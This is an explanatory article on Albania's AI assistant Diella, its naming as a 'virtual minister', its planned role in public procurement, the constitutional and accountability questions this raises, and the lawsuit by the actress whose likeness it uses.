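# Albania's AI "minister" Diella and the oversight of public procurement

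## What is Diella, and why did Albania make it a minister?

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, is a software assistant with an animated face that the Albanian state runs on e-Albania, its online portal for public services. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, named Diella Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. He said it would take over decisions in public procurement, the buying of goods, services and building works by public bodies. Albania became the first country to give software a place in its cabinet, at least in name.

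Rama's promise was about tenders, in which companies submit competing bids for a public contract. Its value depends on what happens during a tender, and much of that happens before anyone picks a winner.

### The stages of a tender

A tender runs in roughly this order:

1. A public body establishes a need. A hospital, say, wants ten ambulances by the spring.
2. Officials write the technical specification, the document that says what the winning bidder must deliver and what bidders must be able to do. For the ambulances it might cover engines and medical equipment, and also the turnover and past contracts that a supplier has to show.
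3. The contracting authority, meaning the public body that runs the tender and signs the contract, sets a price ceiling. This is the highest sum it will pay (in Albanian, "fondi limit").
4. The authority publishes an invitation to bid, with the documents and a deadline.
5. Companies submit their bids: a price, and papers to prove that they qualify.
6. Evaluators check the papers, reject bids that fall short of the specification and rank the rest, on price alone or on price and quality together.
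7. The authority awards the contract.
8. Losing bidders may file a complaint. In Albania the Public Procurement Commission rules on these.
9. Once the contract is running, the authority monitors it: it checks deliveries, approves payments, and accepts or refuses changes to the terms.

People make choices at each of these points, and an early choice can settle a later one. If the specification describes a model that only one dealer sells, even honest evaluators will choose that dealer.

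Much of Albania's public procurement already ran on computers before Rama's announcement. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that reviews governments' reform plans, assessed Albania's plan for 2023 to 2025. Its *Albania 2023 2025 Results Report* (2026) credits the country's Public Procurement Agency with better electronic tendering systems and stronger monitoring. It also finds that the Public Procurement Commission had moved the whole complaints process online, and it rates the early results as moderate. Rama's announcement added the idea that software would make the decisions.

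### Why tenders matter in Albania

Corruption has been a leading political issue in Albania since communist rule fell in 1990, according to The Independent's *European country appoints AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. Public procurement has been a persistent weak spot, and the European Union has repeatedly raised concerns about graft in its annual rule-of-law assessments, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, from the law firm Akin Gump, cites the EU's progress report on Albania, which called for continued efforts against corruption and on judicial reform.

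These criticisms matter because Albania wants to join the EU by 2030. Rama set out the timetable in October 2025 at the Berlin Global Dialogue, a conference of politicians and business leaders. According to the Albanian government's transcript, Albania plans to close the technical negotiations in 2027 and leave the member states two years to ratify the result. Global Finance magazine wrote after the appointment that corruption has repeatedly stalled the country's efforts to join, but the talks had sped up by then. Rama told the Berlin audience that in eleven months Albania had opened five of the six "clusters", the groups of subjects into which the EU divides its negotiations.

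In a November 2026 speech, Prime Minister Rama argued that Albanian tenders are better than their reputation. The government's Media and Information Agency published the speech as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Rama said that SIGMA, a joint EU and OECD programme that assesses public administrations, had given Albanian procurement 81 points out of 100, the best score in the region. He also said that contracts negotiated directly with a company, without prior notice, had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012, the year before he took office, to 2.4%, and that 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 had drawn only one bid, against 32.3% in the EU. He compared the scandals to a failed hospital operation, which makes the news while 60,000 successful ones do not.

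Rama chose these figures, but they should be taken seriously. Specialists call a single bid a red flag, meaning a measurable feature of a tender that is associated with corruption but does not prove it. A low share of single bids is a good sign, but it cannot detect a tender in which three colluding companies bid and two intend to lose, or one in which the specification was written to favour one company. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Rama's statement a year earlier that tender decisions had to be removed from the ministries.

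### From chatbot to cabinet

Rama traces Diella to a phone call. The prime minister told the Berlin audience that after ChatGPT came out, he called Mira Murati, an Albanian-born engineer then at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and asked for help in getting Albania into the EU faster. A candidate country has to incorporate all EU law into its own. Rama put this at more than 4,000 laws and bylaws and said the same work had taken Croatia seven years. Murati's team worked with AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society, which runs the state's computer systems, and Microsoft joined later. Rama said the resulting tools' accuracy had risen from around 85% to more than 98%, but he didn't explain how it was measured.

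Rama credits all of this to Diella, but the first version was much simpler. It went live on e-Albania on 19 January 2025 as a text assistant that answered citizens' typed questions by pointing them to the right service. A second version, some months later, added a voice and an animated woman. Global Government Forum's *Albania introduces AI-powered minister to end corruption in public procurement* (2025) identifies her dress as the folk costume of Zadrima, a region in northern Albania. The face and voice belong to the actress Anila Bisha, whose agreement with the state ran until December 2025. In February 2026, the German broadcaster DW reported that Bisha had asked a court to suspend the use of her image and voice and was seeking €1 million in damages. Rama and AKSHI are among the defendants.

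AKSHI built the assistant on "Azure OpenAI and Microsoft AI models", according to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's large language models through Azure, its cloud service. These models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text in answer to a request. AKSHI wrote the workflows and scripts that steer the replies. When someone asks for a birth certificate, for example, the language model interprets the request, a script leads the user to the matching service, and the portal's existing systems fetch the record and produce the certificate. Diella helps citizens by interpreting their requests and directing them to the right service among more than a thousand online, which is a very different task from judging bids for a motorway.

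The same division of labour explains a muddle over numbers. Press reports on how many documents Diella has issued range from about 36,000 to nearly a million, and they are counting different things:

| Where the figure appears | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Official profile | 972,000 | Interactions with the assistant up to September 2025 |
| Official profile | 36,000 | Documents from the portal that carry Diella's digital seal |
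| Dawn | 36,600 | Digital documents that the assistant "helped issue" |
| The Independent | About one million | "Digital documents" that it helped users to receive |
| Fortune | About one million | "Digital inquiries and documents" together |

The first two figures come from the Albanian Government's page on Diella. Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025) also relies on official figures, and its number is close to the count of sealed documents. The Independent's figure of a million is almost certainly the count of interactions, mislabeled, and Fortune's wording a week later (2025) is more accurate. Even the smaller number slightly overstates what Diella did, since the portal's older systems produced the documents. Diella has improved since then, and in November 2026 the government demonstrated a version that fills in forms from spoken commands.

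The Socialist Party won a fourth term in May 2025, with 83 of the 140 seats in parliament. That summer Rama talked about the possibility of a digital minister, and even of an AI prime minister one day, but few people expected anything to come of it soon. On 11 September he presented his new cabinet, which included Diella, to a party assembly in Tirana. The next day President Bajram Begaj signed the decree that appointed Rama prime minister and made him responsible for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister.

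That decree named no ministers. Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?* quotes a statement the president's office made at the time, which said that later decrees would name the ministers and that Article 2 only assigned the prime minister "a specific function". Diella was not on the list of ministers Begaj approved on 15 September, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). It is therefore disputed whether software legally holds the office. Begaj was careful about this from the start and did not call the role a ministerial post when journalists asked about the constitution, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

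Diella's title is "Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence" in the decree and "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", the official style, on the government's website. Neither title mentions procurement, and nor does the website's page on Diella. The mission described there covers easier access to public services, the digitisation of documents and state processes, and the use of AI in "the most critical sectors".

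### Rama's case

But tenders were the point of the announcement. Rama promised that "public tenders will be 100% free of corruption", a slogan less convincing than the argument behind it.

The case for Diella starts with kinship. Albania is a small country, and an official who runs a tender will often know the bidders or their families. Alfapress's translation of a January 2026 *New York Times* interview quotes Prime Minister Rama as saying "we are a country where we are all related", and that fair and transparent dealings are not easy in such a place. Even an evaluator who would never take a bribe may find it hard to disqualify a cousin's firm, and may be afraid to disqualify one that belongs to someone dangerous.

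Software has no such ties. In a British radio interview, which Euronews Albania's *Rama* reports, the prime minister said that Diella "doesn't get tired, and has no personal interests", and added, "She has no cousins". Threats do not work on it either, because it has nothing to lose. In the summary by Tirana Times (2025), the claim is that Diella is immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

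Rama told the party assembly that decisions on tenders would leave the ministries step by step and pass "into the hands of Diella". If ministers have no say over a contract, companies have no reason to bribe them for it. This argument would hold, to a degree, for any arrangement that took tenders away from the people who now control them, even one without sophisticated software.

Rama also said that every public fund that went through a tender would be "100% legible". A computer system can log each document it receives and each score it gives, so an auditor can later retrace the steps, which is not possible with a conversation in a restaurant. The prime minister has cited a political benefit too, and has admitted to some showmanship in pursuing it. In remarks carried by Jagonews24, he said that Diella "puts pressure on other ministers and agencies" to work differently, and called this the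 biggest advantage he expected.

Some outsiders find this persuasive up to a point. Andi Hoxhaj of King's College London, a specialist on governance in the Balkans, told the same outlet that AI could assess objectively whether a company meets the criteria of a tender, "if programmed correctly". That condition matters a great deal, because the people who program the software and write the specification it applies may have relatives to favour. By Diella's first anniversary, AKSHI itself was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

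Rama's account of Diella has also changed. Six weeks after the promise to the party assembly, he told the Berlin audience that people would complete the last step in the planned AI procurement system, because "the final decision should always be the humans".

The Berlin appearance drew more attention for another announcement, that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children". McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* (2025) explains that these were to be AI assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament, that would follow sessions and suggest replies. Press coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no report that the government has delivered them.

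Rama's emphasis had moved further by the time he spoke at the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said Albania had brought AI into the structure of its government to make public services more accessible, procedures more transparent and the state more accountable, not to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. He said that no machine "carries democratic legitimacy", and that every decision affecting the public must still be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can answer for it. The report of the speech contains no promise of corruption-free tenders.

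The later position is much easier to defend as a principle of government, but it gives up a good part of the original argument. If a person makes the final decision on a contract, that person can take a bribe or do a cousin a favour, so it matters much less that the software cannot. The main remaining argument is that an official who overrules the software's assessment would have to do so in writing, where others could see it. That could deter corruption, provided that people outside the government can read the record and know how the software reached its assessment. A month after the appointment, DW found that the government had published no details of Diella's training data, its code or the people who supervise it.

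## What work does Diella do in public tenders?

As of early December 2026, Diella appears to do no work in real tenders. There is no public record of it evaluating or deciding one, and the procurement system to be named after it is still a plan.

On 17 November 2026, Rama said the state was "ready to start work" on building the system and that Diella was still in preparation for it, according to the transcript from the Media and Information Agency. He would probably not have said this if he had a working system to show, though a quiet trial might leave no public trace.

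### Three things with one name

Much of the confusion comes from the name, which covers an assistant, a character and a plan.

The assistant is the one on e-Albania, and it plays no part in choosing contractors.

Diella's on-screen character is an animated woman who delivers speeches in government videos as the minister. The government used one of these videos on 17 November to present its new purchasing model, according to 24 Orë's *Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The video is not evidence that the government has software able to judge a bid.

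The AI system planned for tenders may be separate software from Diella, the assistant on e-Albania. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the civil society group European Movement Albania, Brojka (2026) inferred from enquiries and public information that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for the job. In a speech six months later, Rama used Diella's name for almost every part of the plan. Both accounts can be true, since the government could give a new system Diella's name and face. In that case, the assistant's record on e-Albania would be very little evidence of how well the new system will handle tenders.

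### From 95% by 2026 to "ready to start"

The plan predates Diella's appointment as minister. In spring 2025, Rama said at a Franco-Albanian Week event that AI would power 95% of the procurement process, according to Tirfax News. Albania was developing the system with Microsoft, and it would remove human contact from nearly every stage. "By the end of next year, we expect it to be fully operational," he said, meaning the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the 95% referred to the steps in a tender, the contracts, the staff hours or something else.

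When Diella joined the cabinet that September, the promise grew to cover all decisions on public tenders, The Journal reported. Diella would take them over in steps, but Rama set no date. By October he had reserved the final decision for people, and there is no sign that any ministry handed its tenders to Diella over the following year.

The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave a target start date at a signing ceremony in Tirana on 9 September 2026, but the government's website reports it unclearly. The official account, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the target as autumn of next year, which would be 2027, but its headline uses the phrase "vjeshtës së ardhshme", which can also mean "the coming autumn".

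A month later, after a cabinet meeting on 7 October, Ibrahimaj said she expected the use of AI in procurement to begin "very soon, within the autumn of this year". Gazeta Shqip's *Nga “Pasqyrë Albania” te marrëveshja me Francën për ujësjellësin e Durrësit* and Koha Jonë's *Ibrahimaj* (2026) both carry the quotation. The target was therefore autumn 2026, and the later date on the government's page probably came from misreading an ambiguous phrase.

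Ibrahimaj also said that the government was close to settling the details. Less than six weeks later, Rama was ready to start building. These statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps a limited tool, such as one that drafts documents, will be used before the rest of the system exists. Or perhaps Ibrahimaj, who spoke of starting "the procedures" for using AI, meant only preparations. Either way, the full system that Rama promised for the end of 2026 is very unlikely to arrive on time. The government had set the same deadline for the 83 parliamentary assistants, according to McCarthy Tétrault.

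Rama's statements about the role of people also shifted within a week. On 11 November the news site 24 Orë reported that he was aiming for a procurement process "entirely" through AI. On 17 November he said that decisions would remain human. The two statements are compatible if software prepares everything and a person approves the result, but the value of that approval then depends largely on what the person sees and has time to check.

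At the same event, Rama announced a second assistant, Gjoni. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* describes it as a virtual assistant that will join Diella in the new system. Rama said Gjoni would appear soon and deal with "a series of procurement processes", but he did not say which ones or why the work needs two assistants.

### The new purchasing model

The main change announced on 17 November does not depend on AI. The government wants the Central Purchasing Operator, the state body that runs tenders for ministries and other institutions, to handle many more of them. Rama said the Operator had for the first time joined the discussions on the following year's budget, so that ministries could plan their purchases together with the money for them. Companies should then learn earlier what the state intends to buy, according to Ibrahimaj in 24 Orë's *Përmirësohen standardet*.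 The public broadcaster RTSH reported that Rama also wants local government to move towards central purchasing.

Decisions on tenders may leave the ministries, as promised in September 2025, but they will go to officials at the Operator, not to software. That could still weaken ministers' control over contracts, which was the most convincing part of Rama's case. It would also concentrate the decisions of many offices in one.

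Ibrahimaj described a second change in October. The government would link the computer systems of the finance ministry, the Public Procurement Agency and the Operator with those that track contracts and the one through which businesses report their invoices for tax. A public platform, PasqyraAlbania ("Mirror Albania"), would show citizens which tenders had taken place, their results and how the winners were carrying out their contracts. Ordinary databases could do all of this, and if it works, an outsider could follow the money for a contract from the budget to the invoice.

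The Operator has help from UNOPS, the United Nations Office for Project Services, which buys goods and manages projects for UN agencies and governments. The September ceremony was for their agreement. Koha Jonë's *Prokurojmë së bashku për Shqipërinë Evropiane* (2026) names the signatories as Jonaid Myzyri, the Operator's administrator, and Sabine Kania, who heads the UNOPS office for Albania and Kosovo. UNOPS is to give six months of technical support to train the Operator's staff, improve its internal procedures and bring its practices closer to international standards.

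The government's account adds strategic purchasing and wider use of technology to that list. Neither account mentions building, testing or auditing an AI system, so the UN's involvement is no assurance that Diella works. If the six months run from the signing, the UN's support will end in March 2027, quite possibly before there is a finished system to examine.

### What the planned system would do

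Rama's speech is the fullest public description of the system, but it is closer to a list of functions than to a design. The table lists those functions in the order they would be carried out. Of the inputs and outputs shown, Rama described only the company file and the use of EU forms. The rest are inferences about what each function would need and produce.

| Function | What would go in | What would come out |
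|---|---|---|
| Company file | Records from more than 40 public registers | A virtual file on each company, in place of certificates |
| Technical specification | The institution's request, and probably earlier tenders | A draft specification |
| Price ceiling | Probably past contract prices and market prices | A proposed ceiling |
| Risk analysis | Draft documents, bids and company files | Warnings for officials |
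| Publication | The approved documents | A notice on the EU's standard forms |
| Examination of bids | Bids, specification and company files | A check of who qualifies, and perhaps a ranking |

The company file is the most concrete part of Diella's role in tenders. Rama said that businesses would no longer have to gather papers for a bid, because the information would pass through Diella from a file that opens "with a single click". This is also the most plausible part, because it resembles retrieving citizens' records on e-Albania. Its accuracy would depend on the registers, and an out-of-date register could make an honest company look unqualified.

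The EU forms, known as eForms, are also ordinary digitisation. They are standard electronic notices that put each item of information, such as a price or a deadline, in its own field, so anyone with a computer can compare thousands of tenders.

Rama's speech was vaguest about the functions that matter most to a corrupt official. He said that drafting specifications, calculating price ceilings, and examining and evaluating bids would all be "under Diella's supervision". This could mean that the software does this work and officials approve it, or equally that officials do the work and the software checks it for irregularities. The two systems would have different weaknesses, and the speech does not make clear which one Albania will build.

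The law does not settle it either. Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to allow some use of AI, and Brojka lists four purposes:

- help with drafting tender documents
- support for electronic auctions and for "dynamic purchasing", in which suppliers can join an approved list at any time
- automatic freezing and unfreezing of a tender when someone files a complaint
- monitoring of contracts.

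This list does not include evaluating bids, which was central to the original promise. Brojka calls the amendments permissive and unspecific, so the government may argue that they leave room for bid evaluation. A procurement expert Brojka interviewed thought AI could help evaluators with guiding questions, or with numerical scores in place of words such as "sufficient". In November, Rama mentioned a further draft law, but said only that it would complete the alignment with EU rules.

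### An invented tender

The following example uses the hospital that wants ten ambulances to show how the parts might fit together. The companies and prices are invented, and the example assumes that software prepares each step and a person approves it, which is one reading of Rama's statement that decisions will remain human.

1. The hospital asks for ten ambulances by the spring, and the Central Purchasing Operator adds them to its plan for the year. *A person decides:* the hospital's director confirms the need.
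2. The software drafts a specification from the request and from earlier ambulance tenders. It copies an engine requirement that only one dealer can meet, and the risk analysis produces a warning. *A person decides:* an official at the Operator deletes the requirement.
3. The software finds that similar ambulances recently cost between €70,000 and €80,000 each, and proposes a ceiling of €780,000 for the ten. *A person decides:* the official accepts the figure.
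4. The software fills in the EU form. *A person decides:* the official approves the notice for publication.
5. Company A bids €690,000, Company B €735,000 and Company C €748,000. The software opens their files. The tax register shows an unpaid debt for A, and the business register shows that B and C share an address.
6. The software marks A as unqualified, ranks B above C and attaches a warning about the address. *A person decides:* the evaluators could ask A about the debt, or look into the link between B and C. They do neither, and accept the ranking.
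7. *A person decides:* the head of the Operator signs a contract with B, for €45,000 more than A had asked.
8. Company A reads the record of the process and sees why it lost. It had paid the debt two days before the deadline, but the register had not caught up. It files a complaint. *A person decides:* the members of the Public Procurement Commission rule on it.

The software does nearly all the work here, although people make every decision. The outcome still depends on an old entry in a register and on two questions that nobody asked. Evaluators who wanted B to win could have helped it without falsifying anything, by leaving the software's output unchanged.

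### What losing bidders could check

The last step of the example rests on Rama's promise of 17 November that the process would be open to checking by hand, so losing bidders could go through its sheets one by one. He wanted the public to be convinced that there are "rightful winners" and deserving losers. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes him as saying that the process would not be "closed inside Diella's screen".

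The commitment to a system that people can check by hand is the most useful one in the speech, and it would limit how the system can work. A bidder can redo a price comparison and check a yes-or-no requirement against a certificate. If a large language model scores a written proposal, the record could show the score and a stated reason, but the bidder could not work through the calculation that produced the score, and the same model might give a slightly different score on another day. To keep the commitment, the system would have to leave most of the scoring to fixed rules or to evaluators who explain their marks.

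Bidders would also need to know the rules in advance, and the government does not appear to have published any. It also does not seem to have named the model the procurement system will use, the registers that will supply its data or the warning signs the risk analysis will look for. There are no public test results, such as a comparison of the software's rankings with those of experienced evaluators on old tenders. There are no sample logs and no rule on whether an official who overrides the software must record a reason.

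Brojka asked the Public Procurement Agency and AKSHI for some of this information. The Public Procurement Agency replied that its staff receive regular training on technology, including AI, but it was unclear whether the training covered the use of AI in public administration. AKSHI, which was expected to buy the system, had not answered by the time the paper came out in May 2026. Brojka also found no published assessment of why procurement needed AI or how the public would benefit, and found that the amended law neither lists the risks nor names the institution that would be liable if something went wrong.

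## Can software lawfully be a minister, and who answers for its decisions?

Diella is almost certainly not legally a minister. President Begaj did not appoint it as one, it swore no oath, and the decree behind its title makes Rama responsible for Diella. No court appears to have ruled on the question, though, and the government has kept using the title. For tenders, the harder problem is practical, because a person will sign each decision but may have had little to do with making it.

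### The decree and the constitution

The legal basis for Diella's title is one sentence in Article 2 of the decree of 12 September 2025. In the translation given by Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, Rama "shall also exercise responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence named Diella. Other English versions use "virtual minister" instead of "ministry". The difference matters because a prime minister can run a ministry himself without implying that the ministry is a person. The Albanian Government's list of the new cabinet uses "virtual Ministry" and mentions it only in the line on Rama's duties.

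The table compares Diella's position with the constitution's main rules on ministers. It uses the 2016 English text published by the Constitute Project, an online collection of constitutions.

| Article | Rule for ministers | Diella's position |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | The president appoints a minister on the prime minister's proposal, and parliament reviews the decree | Not among the 16 ministers whom Begaj appointed |
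| 99 | A minister swears an oath before the president | Not among those listed as ministers at the swearing-in |
| 100 | The prime minister and the proposing minister sign a cabinet act to make it valid | Has no legal signature |
| 102 | A minister directs the work within his powers "under his responsibility" | The decree gives the responsibility to Rama |
| 103 | A minister must have "the capacity to be a deputy", meaning a member of parliament | Is not a citizen, and only adult citizens can stand for parliament |

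A title and a picture do not make Diella a minister. Even if parliament's vote on the cabinet was meant to include Diella, Article 98 would still require a decree from the president. Rama encouraged the view that Diella holds the office anyway when he told parliament on 18 September 2025 that he regretted the opposition to Diella "as a member of the new Cabinet". bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’* reports that the government's website shows the avatar alongside photographs of Rama and his then deputy.

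On the other reading, Rama holds the responsibility and Diella is a tool he uses. This fits the texts much better, and Rama has supported it himself. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he said at the launch of a platform for start-ups, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. The president's office took a similar position in September 2025. It told journalists who asked about Articles 102 and 103 that the prime minister met their requirements, as Euronews Albania reported, but it made no such claim for Diella.

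This second reading also has a weak point, which is the president's powers. Article 94 of the constitution limits the president to powers that the constitution expressly recognises and that laws grant. Article 102 lets the prime minister perform other duties "prescribed in the Constitution and the laws", but a presidential decree is neither. The president's office said that Article 2 of the decree followed the winning party's proposal, but the constitution gives that party a say in who becomes prime minister, not in what extra duties the job includes.

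A defender of the decree could reply that Article 2 added nothing, because the prime minister already supervises the central administration, which includes AKSHI, and so was already responsible for its software. That is probably the best defence available, but it means the title of "virtual minister" gives Diella no powers. Any role Diella had in procurement, including deciding tenders, would have to come from procurement law.

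### The opposition's objections

Gazment Bardhi, parliamentary leader of the Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, considered Diella's ministerial status unconstitutional. He also called Diella "a propaganda fantasy" and a "virtual façade" behind which the government hid its thefts.

The constitutional objection is strong against the claim that Diella is a minister, for the reasons in the table. It is weaker against the decree, which does not appoint Diella to anything. The opposition also objected to the decree, including the direct responsibility it gave the prime minister, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*. This is a separate complaint about too much power in one man's hands. IEŚ (2025), a Polish research institute that studies Central Europe, wrote more generally that the concentration of power in Rama's hands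 raised doubts about whether Albania could meet the EU's conditions within five years.

The party did not give enough evidence for its charge that Diella conceals theft. Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, noted that the opposition did not explain how the government would use Diella to hide corruption. A minister could blame the software for a decision that people had arranged, or the government could use Diella as a distraction. Nina Markovic Khaze made a milder version of the distraction argument for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in November 2025, in a piece whose title called Diella "impressive spectacle, questionable reform".

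### The session of 18 September 2025

The conflict over both objections peaked when Rama asked parliament to approve his government. He began by telling the opposition that it could have as much time as it wanted, but that if its members made noise or banged on tables, the government would stay only for the vote.

Rama then asked for the floor to be given to Diella. According to the Albanian Government's transcript, he said that Diella came under the decree "as part of my responsibility", and that his own speaking time was therefore "the only moment when she can address Parliament". The other ministers were to present their areas themselves. Rama thus conceded, while presenting Diella as a cabinet member, that it had no right to speak in Parliament as one.

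The avatar appeared on two large screens and gave a three-minute speech that included a reply to the constitutional objection. According to the speech, the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", but of duties, accountability, transparency and service without discrimination. The speech presented Diella as meeting those standards at least as strictly as its human colleagues. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* quotes more of the speech, including the complaint that being called unconstitutional "has hurt me" and the claim that "the real danger to constitutions has never been machines", but inhumane decisions by people in power.

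The speech is quite good rhetoric, but it does not answer the objection. The constitution does set standards of conduct for ministers, but it also has rules on who may become one and how. The speech even includes an admission of one of the most important facts: "True I have no citizenship". It is also odd to claim that software is accountable, because a minister is accountable only in that he can lose his job, his reputation or his liberty, and Diella has none of these.

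Opposition members banged on their tables, and the speaker cut the debate short. The session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote, and the government's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. The Democrats asked for the session to be repeated because the Socialists had cancelled the debate. The political analyst Andi Bushati called it unprecedented for such a session to end without the usual exchange between government and opposition.

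Parliament approved a government with a "virtual minister" without debating what that meant. The opposition's protest contributed to this, as did Rama's decision to spend part of the session on a video that was bound to provoke one.

### Did anyone go to the Constitutional Court?

Sali Berisha, the Democratic Party leader and a former president and prime minister, said the party would take the decree to the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. There appears to be no public record that the party did so, or of any ruling on Diella up to early December 2026.

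The party had the numbers to bring a case. Doing so takes one-fifth of the members of parliament, or 28, and the coalition it led had won 50 seats, according to Value The Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. The party was also willing to go to court. On 12 November 2025, a group of 38 members, represented by Bardhi, took parliament to the same court for refusing to set up two committees of inquiry on other matters.

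A challenge to Diella may have looked harder to win. Albania's Constitutional Court can review "normative acts", which lay down general rules, but a decree appointing one prime minister may not qualify. The court can also settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but *Vendim nr. 62, datë 01.06.2026* (2026), its decision in the inquiries case, explains that such cases must be filed within six months. For the decree of September 2025, that period ended in March 2026.

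A dispute over a tender could still raise the question again. A company that lost a contract on the software's advice could go to the ordinary courts, and a judge who thought the underlying law unconstitutional would have to suspend the case and refer the matter to the Constitutional Court. The company could also complain to the Constitutional Court directly once it had exhausted its other remedies, if it could show a breach of its fundamental rights. Such a case would be a better test than the decree, because the judges would be considering an actual decision and its effect on the company that lost the contract.

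### When a bidder loses on the software's advice

In the ambulance example, Company A offered the lowest price but lost because the software relied on an out-of-date tax register. Suppose the company wants someone to answer for that error.

The company would first ask for reasons, which have to come from the contracting authority, in this example the Central Purchasing Operator. Here the authority can simply say that the register showed a debt. A score from a large language model would be harder to justify, since nobody can recalculate it by hand. A company cannot contest a score unless it knows which requirement it failed and on what evidence.

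The Public Procurement Commission would hear a bidder's complaint. It can check a tax certificate against a register without knowing anything about AI. To judge a score from a language model, it would need the instructions given to the model, the version used, the logs, and staff who could understand them. If the Commission could not examine how the decision was made, the right to complain would do bidders little good. Erjon Curraj raised this problem in Balkan Insight in September 2025, warning that using AI to evaluate bids could undermine due process. Curraj still thought the ambition behind Diella reasonable, since standard criteria and digital trails could reduce officials' discretion.

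If A wanted compensation, it would have to work out whom to sue. The Operator signed the contract, AKSHI may have supplied the software, the tax authority kept the register, and a private company may have built the model. Each could blame another. Brojka found that the amended procurement law does not name which institution would be liable.

The law on dismissal is simpler. The Operator's staff can lose their jobs under the ordinary rules for public employees. The president can dismiss a minister, but only on Rama's proposal. Rama answers to parliament, where 28 members can propose a motion of no confidence. The motion passes only if at least 71 members, more than half of the total, elect a new prime minister in the same vote. The Socialists won 83 seats, so Rama's responsibility for Diella means little in practice unless his own party turns against him.

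Criminal responsibility also falls on people, as the case of a human minister illustrates. Albania's special court against corruption suspended Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister and infrastructure minister, over alleged unequal treatment of bidders. The case concerned the Llogara Tunnel and a section of the Grand Ring Road, according to Alfapress' *The “Balluku” case and the constitutional doubts about a decision without precedent*. The government argued that the suspension breached Balluku's immunity and left an "institutional vacuum".

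The prime minister brought the resulting case, which the Constitutional Court of Albania decided in *Decision no. 8, dated 06.02.2026* (2026). The judges split four to four, which left the suspension in force, according to Himara.gr's *Albania*. The court added that ministers are subject to the same rules of law as other public officials. No court had yet ruled on the charges against Balluku, but Balluku was a person whom prosecutors could charge and judges could suspend.

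Diella cannot be prosecuted, so prosecutors would have to find the person who rigged the tender, and the software could make that harder. An official who approved a rigged ranking could say that he had trusted the system, and a programmer who had manipulated it could say that the official made the decision. Logs would help if they recorded changes to the software as well as its results, and if the people under suspicion did not control them. The second condition matters because AKSHI's own leaders face a criminal case over tenders.

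### The lawsuit over Diella's face

Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella uses, has already tried to hold someone accountable for it in court. She was at home on 11 September 2025, watching the presentation of the new cabinet, when she saw Diella introduced as a minister. "I laughed about it with my family at first," she told Shehu (2026) in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*.

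According to Bisha's court filing, she signed a contract in December 2024 that allowed the e-Albania assistant to use her image and voice for one year. Himara.gr's *Albania's AI Minister in court for impersonation* reports that the contract was with a company called Aleat. Bisha says nobody told her about a ministerial role. "It's an exploitation of my identity and my personal data," she told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Courthouse News.

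Anila Bisha's €1 million suit names Rama, AKSHI, the Council of Ministers and a company that Tirana Times (2026) identifies as the state-owned Apel. She also asked the Administrative Court to stop the use of her likeness until it had ruled on the case. Manjola Hasa, director of the government's Media and Information Agency, said that Bisha was exercising a legal right but that the claim was unfounded, according to Vox News' *The government reacts after actress Anila Bisha requested the suspension of "Diella"* (2026).

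On the facts as Bisha describes them, she has a good case. Elton Peppo, who teaches law at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that a person's face and voice are personal data under Albanian law, and that any use beyond the agreed period or purpose is a breach. This raises the questions of whether a speech to parliament counts as work for an e-Albania assistant, which seems a stretch, and whether the government kept using her likeness after the contract expired. The contract's wording, which has not been tested in public, may give the government an answer to both.

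The court scheduled a hearing on the temporary ban for 23 February 2026. The press does not appear to have reported a ruling since, on either the ban or the damages. The Diella character was still presenting government policy in a video that November, so if a judge did order a ban, it did not end the character's appearances.

To sue over the use of her face, Bisha's lawyers had to identify the institutions and people responsible for Diella, and they named four defendants rather than Diella itself. A losing bidder who wanted to challenge a score would have to do the same, with much less idea of who had done what.

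### Does it help that a person decides?

The government answers most of these worries by saying that people will make the decisions. McCarthy Tétrault, drawing on an October 2025 article in *Time*, described a more specific safeguard than Rama did in his speeches. At each stage where Diella was used, a human procurement expert would review its recommendation before it became official.

Having an official sign the decision works legally, because there is then someone to question, sue or dismiss. It also meets the standard Rama himself stated at the United Nations, that a named person must be able to answer for every public decision. But an official can sign without really deciding anything.

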